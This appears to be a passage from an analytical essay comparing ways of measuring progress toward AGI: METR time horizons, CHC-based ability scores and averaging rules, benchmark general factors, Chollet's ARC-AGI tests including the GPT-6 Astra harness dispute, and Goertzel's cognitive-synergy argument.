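A longer horizon is evidence of progress toward AGI only if tasks that take people longer are also harder in the ways that matter for general intelligence. There are reasons to think they are. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand. Such a task requires planning, noticing mistakes and changing course, which would be useful in almost any kind of work.

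But people can also be slow because they type slowly or have to look things up, and a machine may avoid both delays without planning any better. Human time is also a rough guide to how hard a task is for a given model. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time accounted for everything that made a task hard for GPT-5, tasks of similar length would have had similar success rates.

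A sceptic can also explain the rising horizons without general progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. METR's original tasks were all checkable. If laboratories can lengthen horizons by training on similar tasks, a longer horizon was fairly likely even without progress elsewhere, so its likelihood ratio is low.

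METR's November report included tests of this explanation. METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second result supports the sceptic more than the first, because the first is hard to interpret without knowing how many evaluations designed by people the staff would have judged useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

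Other critics object that 50 per cent is a low standard. If a job has ten steps and any failure ruins it, a worker who gets each step right half the time finishes about one job in a thousand. At 80 per cent, the worker finishes about one in nine. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, but says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the 50 and 80 per cent trends, which are very similar. That is a reasonable answer about the rate of progress, but it doesn't show how far models still have to go. On the example curve above, a model with a one-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 36 seconds.

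In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human testers were a small, biased sample. METR's original paper had already conceded much of the point about tasks, listing differences from real work such as automatic scoring, no other people to cooperate or compete with, and few penalties for a single mistake. METR also warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a professional's daily work, and reports that models did worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole. In support of the chart, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels.

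OpenAI internally measures the length of real research tasks its models can do with 80 per cent success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that this length grew from June to October 2026, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is a stronger objection to the extrapolations than to the chart, since the data cover only four months at one company. Still, Nilsson and OpenAI wanted to measure real work, and METR's tasks are a substitute for it.

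Naam and METR both think tests should measure what a machine can do at work. They disagree about how well tidy tasks represent that work, and data on real work could largely settle the disagreement. Such data would not satisfy someone who thinks machines can do a great deal of work without having the abilities that make up intelligence.

### A profile of human abilities

Psychologists have mostly studied intelligence by giving people many tests and checking which scores correlate. If people who do well at one kind of puzzle also tend to do well at another, the two puzzles may depend on the same ability. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of tests whose scores correlate. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory organizes the results of about a century of this work into a hierarchy of abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes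 a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew that has general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge and short-term memory, but also smell, touch and physical coordination.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, McGrew and colleagues, 2025) turns this theory into a measure of progress. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It leaves out McGrew's six physical or sensory abilities, because the aim is to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs, and groups the rest into ten domains. Each domain is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

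| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

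GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience, and Hendrycks and colleagues found no progress between the two models in this domain. A system with this ability could recall the gist of a story or a short sequence of words after a delay, or apply a user's correction later without a reminder, as most adults can without effort.

Over the same period, METR's time horizon grew from 4 minutes to 3 hours. The two results are compatible because METR's tasks are self-contained. METR likens its human testers to new hires or freelancers who do not yet know the project. Forgetting everything between tasks matters little on such a test, but it would matter a lot in a job where people improve by remembering past mistakes. Someone who thinks intelligence is the ability to complete tasks can count the longer horizon as a large step, while someone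 who thinks AGI needs every major human ability would point to the zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

There are reasonable alternatives to the abilities chosen in *A Definition of AGI*. The framework that Burnell and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind in March 2026 also draws on psychology and neuroscience and has ten parts, but the parts are different. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The framework leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware, whereas *A Definition of AGI* gives speed 10 points out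 of 100, understanding what other people think and want 2, and planning 1.

Burnell and colleagues also suggest a different way to compare machines with people. A large sample of adults, representative of the population but with at least an upper secondary education, would take the same tests under the same conditions as the machine. For each faculty, evaluators would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the machine outperformed. The result is a profile with ten percentiles, which one need not average. A machine above the median on all ten would be more unusual than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on every one. (They are related in people, so the true share is higher.)

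The profiles published so far describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and were working with academics to build more. They also admit that some aspects of human cognition may not matter in machines, and that machines may have processes people lack. But they are still committed to a theory, because they expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

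### What the averaging rule assumes

Psychology can suggest a list of abilities, but it does not settle how to combine them. *A Definition of AGI* weights its ten domains equally to prioritise breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that whoever applies the definition still chooses the weights, the rule for adding up scores, and how to adapt human tests to machines. McGrew's list, for example, has a single ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, while Hendrycks and colleagues have two domains. The split is defensible, but it doubles the weight of long-term memory. If the two domains were merged and their scores averaged, GPT-5 would score 61 per cent instead of 57.

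*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but changes the weights more. It keeps only five domains and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, citing evidence that the body is central to human cognition. A system that scores 90 per cent on the other four domains, but zero on sensorimotor ability because it cannot move, would get 45 per cent overall under this rule. It would get 72 per cent if all five domains counted equally, and 90 per cent if sensorimotor ability did not count, as in *A Definition of AGI*.

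The choice of average also matters. Suppose a system scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 9 × 90 ÷ 10 = 81 per cent, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0. A system that scores 81 per cent on every ability has a mean of 81 per cent either way. The two systems are therefore equally close to AGI by the arithmetic mean, which makes sense if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean makes more sense if each ability is necessary.

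If no ability can score above 100, both averages reach 100 only when every ability does. Below 100, the two averages can differ, so the theory behind the averaging rule affects the measure of progress toward AGI but not the test of whether a system has reached it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected to the arithmetic mean on these grounds. He argued that human abilities depend on each other, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable storage, and that the weakest component often limits an engineered system. His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

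average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati did not pick one value of p. He took the average of the results over the whole range from −1 to 1, which he calls the area under the curve. He then re-scored the two models, using 58 per cent for GPT-5's arithmetic mean instead of 57.

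| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 has a zero among its ten scores, so its geometric mean should be 0. Fourati gets 16 because he replaced each zero with a tiny positive number, which he describes as a minimum detectable competence, so that the formula would still work. Making that number a thousand times smaller would cut the 16 to 8, so we can learn little about GPT-5 from the value. Averaging only over p from 0 to 1 would also change GPT-5's score, from 24 to the mid-forties. A researcher who thinks strength in one ability partly makes up for weakness in another could defend that narrower range.

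A stricter average also changes which improvements look important. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30 per cent on long-term memory storage but was otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, the same as for a 30-point gain in any other domain, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. A laboratory would therefore have to work on memory to raise the geometric mean, though it could raise the arithmetic mean by working on whatever was easiest.

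The strict rule also has a problem: its result depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. Fourati applied it within the domain of on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 0 on adapting to unstated rules. The model's 70 per cent for reasoning fell to 19 with a weighted geometric mean and to 5 with an unweighted one. The more skills a tester lists separately, the more likely it is that one of them will score zero and lower the overall result. In support of his measure, Fourati notes that 24 per cent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10 and 18 per cent. But percentages on different scales can be close by chance, and he compared only two models.

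### The general factor in people and in models

Fourati's argument relies on how abilities correlate in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that the tests share a general factor, g. Psychologists can estimate g with the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, and that g predicts job performance, education and health.

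Psychologists agree more about the correlations among test scores than about their cause. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. But the same correlations could appear if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small processes, or if abilities helped each other grow during childhood. In either case, g would be a useful summary of a person's abilities without being a thing in the brain.

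Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether language models show the same pattern. He treated models as the people and benchmarks as the tests, and collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Scores existed for fewer than half of the combinations of model and benchmark. He had enough data to compare eight of the benchmarks with one another, and all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on five core benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, far more than in people.

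Part of this arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that runs from old models to new ones. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the component's share of the variation fell to 77 per cent. He also compared models released close together. One component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 77 per cent from April to September 2024, and 64 per cent, on four benchmarks, after September 2024. He thinks the general factor was strongest when every laboratory was training larger versions of the same design, and weakened as laboratories began to specialise in reasoning, code or tool use.

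The rise is better supported than the fall. The 92 and 77 per cent figures rest on seven models each, and the 64 per cent figure on four. When scores for seven models on five benchmarks are shuffled, the first component accounts for up to about 58 per cent of the variation in 95 per cent of trials. Both larger figures are clearly above that, but this does not show that the difference between them is real. A separate test found a change in early 2024, though Krakauer warns that it compared almost identical sets of models. He could not confirm that a second factor had appeared. He also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found a general factor accounting for about 66 per cent of the variation. They thought this factor reflected achievement, meaning acquired knowledge, more than intelligence.

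A whole generation of models could show even a perfect general factor and still lack the same human ability, because correlations between test scores depend on differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored 0 on long-term memory storage, and a test on which every model scores 0 cannot correlate with any other test. A model's high score on a few tests is therefore good evidence only about abilities that someone has tested in similar models.

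Test scores may also be correlated for different reasons in language models than in people. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that laboratories build each one to beat its predecessors on known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together without a common mental capacity. Fourati describes the models' weak long-term memory as a bottleneck for the whole system, but such a weakness might limit a person more than a machine that can reason over a very long text in its input. To find out, researchers would have to test whether improving a model's memory improves its other abilities, because correlations between finished models cannot show this.

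If models are specialising, as Krakauer thinks, the weight each benchmark gets in an overall score will matter more. A model that beats another on every benchmark ranks higher under any positive weights, but if one is better at mathematics and the other at code, their order depends on how much each subject counts.

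## Tests of how efficiently a system learns

Tests of work and tests of human abilities both measure what a machine can do at the time of the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can increase a system's skill at almost any task without making it more intelligent. They can build knowledge of the task into the system, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or train it on more data. OpenAI Five, for example, trained on 45,000 years of play before it beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

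Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. A strong human chess player must have learned the game using abilities that would also serve for many other things, whereas a chess program may play well without such abilities. Chollet gives the extreme case of a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each and, in a new situation, copies the response from the nearest stored one. With enough examples, it could play any video game but would have almost no ability to cope with anything else. If developers can prepare a system for a particular test, a high score is likely with or without progress toward AGI, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

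Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He claimed only that this definition would point research in a useful direction, not that it was the one true definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. On that weaker view, learning a new task quickly would still be evidence of intelligence, but learning it slowly would count less against a system than it does under Chollet's definition, since the system might be intelligent in some other way.

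### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Measuring efficiency requires comparing what a system can do after learning with what it had to work from. Chollet expressed both in terms of program length. In his notation, H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S, and H(S | B) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given B. If B contains most of S, H(S | B) is small.

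Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough. Chollet's three terms are then fractions of the length of S:

- Priors (P) are the relevant knowledge in the system before training: P = (H(S) − H(S | system at the start)) ÷ H(S).
- Experience (E) is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, added up step by step and divided by H(S). Once a fast learner has absorbed a lesson, repeating it adds nothing.
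- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is how far the solution lies from what worked in training: GD = H(S | shortest program that was perfect in training, system at the start) ÷ H(S).

For Chollet, a task has no generalisation difficulty if the simplest rule that worked in training also works in the test. He illustrated the difficulty with points on a line. Suppose a system has seen that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, although it is longer.

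The measure itself is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected value of (GD ÷ (P + E))]

where "value" is how much the evaluator cares about the task. The expected value covers the different courses of training that might bring the system to the required skill, and courses that fall short contribute nothing.

For example, suppose S is 1,000 bits long and two learners reach the same skill. Learner A starts with 100 relevant bits, gets 300 from training and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. Learner B starts with 500 bits, gets 400 from training and faces a difficulty of 0.1, so its ratio is 0.1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.11. A's ratio is more than 13 times B's.

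Nobody can compute this formula exactly for a language model, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet proposed approximating it, and advised comparing only systems with similar priors. Researchers can also choose different value weights. Chollet thought the weights should favour tasks that matter to people, because he saw human intelligence, like physical fitness, as a specialised ability with a wide range.

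### From the formula to a grid puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its designers tried to choose puzzles for which every test-taker would have little relevant knowledge and only a few examples, rather than calculating P, E or GD. The puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or very early in life. It consists of knowing that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, and understanding small numbers and basic geometry.

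Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 pairs on average, and then a new input grid. In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape in the input has moved in the output until it touches a blue shape. To solve it, a person or machine has to

1. see the red cells as one object and the blue cells as another;
2. notice that both keep their shape and that only the red one changes place;
3. find a rule that fits every pair. "Move red three cells" may fit one pair but fails if the gap in another is different, whereas "move red toward blue until they touch" fits both;
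4. apply the rule to the new input and fill in the whole output grid, including its height and width.

One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though Chollet allowed three attempts. The original collection had 400 training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 200 private ones, all different. Chollet kept the last set private to stop developers from preparing for particular puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles need several steps or several interacting rules. According to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 in the first version.

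Keeping the answers secret protected the test less than seemed likely in 2019. Chollet had tried to pick tasks for which it was hard to generate more data, but a modern model can write similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own reasoning, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it does not show how much that material raised the score. Under the formula, such training would count as priors and lower the model's intelligence, but the ARC score is not adjusted for it.

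The foundation still regards the earlier scores as informative because it thinks the benchmark detected a real change in the models. Language models that answered without reasoning first did badly on ARC-AGI-1 however large they became, and scores rose only with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. A sceptic can accept that the first jump reflected a real change and still give little weight to later gains, because by then laboratories had more reason and more means to practise for the benchmark.

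### An interactive environment

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small games in which nothing moves until the player acts. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and gets no instructions or stated aim. Depending on the game, the player may be able to use up to five keys, undo an action and click on a cell.

In the environment ka59, the player has to discover that there are two characters, that control can switch from one to the other, and that two outlines on the grid are targets. The foundation divides what this takes into four abilities:

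1. Exploration: press keys and see what changes.
2. Modelling: work out from those changes what each object is and how it behaves.
3. Goal-setting: guess what would win. In ka59 a natural guess would be that the characters have something to do with the outlines.
4. Planning and execution: choose a sequence of moves, and revise it if the game responds unexpectedly.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes mistakes both models made in the benchmark's games. In ka59, GPT-5.5 identified the right objects but never committed to that interpretation. In ar25, which depends on reflection, it named the mirror effect but then went back to comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Opus 4.7 tended instead to commit to a wrong theory. In cn04, it settled on a mistaken theory about a timer and spent its opening moves clicking on things that fitted the theory.

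The designers excluded letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared games for similarity, using a practical version of Chollet's program lengths. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. Random play had to win each level less than once in 10,000 tries, except for the first level of each game, which is a tutorial and may be easier. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level about once in 355 tries.

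The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games and kept only those that at least two of ten people had completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the environments therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that an ordinary person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, had put people reliably above 90 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but it at least based its estimate on gameplay logs.

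### The ARC-AGI-3 score

The score compares the number of actions that the system takes with the number that people took on first meeting the same level:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system takes and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the upper-median performer, who is the third of five. A system scores 25 per cent for the level if it needs twice as many actions as the baseline, and 0 if it does not complete the level.

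Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. (Most games are longer; *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public ones.) Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a system completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 100, 25 and 6.25 per cent, and its score for the game is

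(1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 6.25) ÷ 15 ≈ 11 per cent.

If it had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 6 ÷ 15, or 40 per cent. No system can score more than that for completing three levels out of five, however few actions it uses. The benchmark score is the mean of the scores for all the games.

The foundation changed the rule soon after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the first version, in which h came from the second-best of ten players and a system gained nothing by beating it. The April revision uses the easier baseline described above and adds a small bonus for beating it. Its equation caps h ÷ a at 1.15, which makes the maximum score on a level about 132 per cent, but its explanation gives the maximum as 115 per cent. No game can score above 100 per cent, so the discrepancy matters only when a surplus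 on one level makes up for a shortfall on another.

Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that computation inside the system isn't counted, so a system can compute for any length of time before each move. The foundation calls its decision to measure every kind of efficiency in actions "opinionated". In 2019, Chollet had mentioned computing time, energy and risk as other things one might want a system to limit. The squared penalty stops a system from doing well by blindly trying moves in the game, but the system can still try thousands of moves in its own calculations without being penalised.

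### Scores from 2020 to July 2026

In 2020 the winning program in the first ARC competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5 per cent, from systems that trained further during the test. In 2025 the competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, and the best entry reached 24 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that competition entries run under strict computing limits, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version and 90.4 per cent on the second.

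On ARC-AGI-3, the best commercial model in the foundation's April 2026 report scored 0.50 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, Opus 4.8 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent. In July, Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation credited this to stronger logical reasoning, but adds that Opus 5's developers could have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 and might have trained the model on similar games.

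Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private collection of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement on those games. In one game that used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this was consistent with training on the genre, though his test could not identify what Anthropic had used. This doubt follows from Chollet's theory, because a developer can produce skill at a genre of game through training. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a laboratory can still generate similar games to train on.

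### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results for the same model on the 55 semi-private games. The foundation keeps these games for testing models that run on a company's servers. The two sets of results differed in the harness used. Costs are for the whole run, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
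|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

In the Standard harness, runs with more reasoning cost less because Astra needed fewer moves. In the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness.

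A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to supply whatever the model needs from earlier moves. The Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes, but not its private reasoning. When OpenAI examined the official set-up in July, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 frames.

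The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. When the history grows too long, the adapter compacts it into a shorter version rather than cutting off the beginning. The model can therefore return to a plan it made twenty moves earlier, along with the reasons for it. The foundation calls the preserved reasoning "opaque", meaning that the foundation cannot inspect everything Astra carries forward.

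OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness before Astra's release. Its staff thought GPT-5.6 Sol looked confused on ARC-AGI-3 because it had to work out the game afresh at every move. When they ran it on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI pointed out that its own products use both settings, so a test without them measures a configuration its customers would not normally use. When Astra came out, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cited the 99.9 per cent result as evidence that the model had saturated the benchmark.

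The foundation's position had shifted by then. In March it had planned to publish official scores without any harness, because it thought an AGI should not need "task-specific external handholding". It had good evidence against harnesses built for particular games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses measure the ingenuity of the people who build them.

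It also interpreted the Duke result as showing that models could perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, by contrast, argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. The Duke harness let the model run code that extracted and transformed information from earlier frames, so it may have helped with perception as well as planning.

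The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI published its July results, Chollet still ruled out any harness custom-made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that OpenAI had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were public. His theory supports this distinction, because a harness that contains strategies for the games adds to a system's priors, whereas a place for the system to store its own reasoning contains nothing about the games until the system has played them.

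People can still disagree about where the system under test ends. If the system is the trained network, the Provider Adapter is outside help, although the Standard harness doesn't test the network alone either, because it also carries notes forward. If the system is everything a customer gets from OpenAI, the retained reasoning is part of it, like a person's short-term memory. The human testers kept their memories from one move to the next, and a comparison with people seems fairer if the machine does too. Before the launch, the foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the benchmark would require. If memory is part of the test, a critic can say that the adapter supplies part of what is being tested, while OpenAI can say that the Standard harness removes the ability before testing it.

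ARC Prize reports the two scores separately, saying that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". It treats both as records, and notes that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It was particularly interested in how Astra described the games as logical rules in its own shorthand. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that some technology executives had declared AGI, but that ARC Prize warned against treating a saturated ARC-AGI-3 as proof of it.

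TNW was more critical, and objected especially to the widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which mixes the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8. But TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit. With reasoning retained and compaction on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones that Astra almost completed. At maximum effort the adapter added about 36 points to Astra's score, and the change of model added about 55 in the Standard harness. Both made a large difference, but the size of each contribution depends on what was held fixed.

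### Wang's and Bennett's theories

Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers the equivalent of $13 to $16 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved. These costs don't affect an ARC-AGI-3 score, but they would matter to Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite computing power, has to respond in real time, and must be open to tasks it has no prepared method for. It cannot consider everything it knows before it answers, so it has to choose what to consider.

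Wang and Chollet agree that skill is not intelligence, and Wang would accept that a system with little skill might be more intelligent than an expert program that cannot learn. ARC-AGI-3 suits the first half of Wang's definition well because the player starts without knowing the rules. It suits the second half less well because the game does not advance while the player thinks, and a laboratory can spend more money to let the system think longer. On Wang's theory, Astra's exploration of unfamiliar games would be some evidence of progress, but it would be stronger evidence if the evaluators fixed the time and computing power and interrupted one game with another. If a system's answers improved with experience under those limits, that would be good evidence of progress even if the system finished fewer levels.

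The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also thinks of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. He describes AGI as an "artificial scientist", a machine that could adapt as generally as a human scientist does. Such a machine would have to choose its own experiments and form hypotheses from few observations, without using an enormous amount of energy. Among the hypotheses that fit the data, Bennett prefers the "weakest", the one that commits its holder to no more than the data require, whereas many researchers prefer the simplest. Chollet's example of points on a line is a related argument against preferring simplicity, because the shortest rule failed.

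Playing an ARC-AGI-3 game is a little like doing science, because each move tests hidden rules. Astra's success with few moves would therefore count in its favour on Bennett's theory. Its symbolic descriptions of the games might too, if they still worked when a later level combined the rules in a new way. But people designed each game to have a solution that others could find in about twenty minutes, and the observations contain no measurement errors. Scientists often have to decide which questions are worth asking, and may spend months on an experiment that shows nothing. On Bennett's theory, a system would give stronger evidence of progress if it entered an unfamiliar field, chose a few informative experiments and arrived at a theory that held up in later ones. Bennett would give less weight to a discovery that took a vast search, because a machine can make up for choosing experiments poorly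 by running more of them.

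## Why a partly built general intelligence might score badly

The tests described so far assume that a system nearer to AGI will usually score higher than one further away. In June 2011 Goertzel and Wigmore gave a reason to doubt this. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human-level general intelligence depends on several components that help one another, which they call cognitive synergy. In their own design, OpenCog, the components include several memory systems, each with its own way of learning.
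2. With some components missing, performance collapses instead of falling in proportion. They imagine an AGI with ten components. With eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything.
3. For any single task, someone could build a special-purpose system that is much simpler than six of the ten components and does the task much better than they do.
4. Narrow AI will therefore beat an incomplete AGI on any test of partial progress, so weak intermediate results need not mean that a project is on the wrong path.

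The number ten is only an illustration. Goertzel and Wigmore expected many routes to AGI, with different components, and they admitted that they had proved nothing.

### Plain and "tricky" synergy

The first two steps describe plain cognitive synergy, which is not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose that a system with six of the ten components scores 5 per cent on some test. If the best simple program scores 1 per cent, the incomplete AGI still scores higher, and the test has detected some progress. If a simple program scores 40 per cent, the test ranks the wrong system higher. The third step rules out the first case, and Goertzel and Wigmore call the resulting hypothesis "tricky" cognitive synergy.

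They believe this because a component of an AGI has to work with many others as well as do its own job, which likely makes it more complicated and harder to build than a component that works alone. They had found this in OpenCog, where fitting a process into the whole system tended to take more work than preparing a similar one for separate use. This experience is relevant, but it comes from the builders of one system.

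Robotics provides some evidence for the third step. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French company Gobano Robotics that only folds towels. The company claims that the machine worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5 per cent success rate, at 68 per cent of a human worker's pace. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that the robots in commercial use mostly do simple tasks for which purpose-built systems work well.

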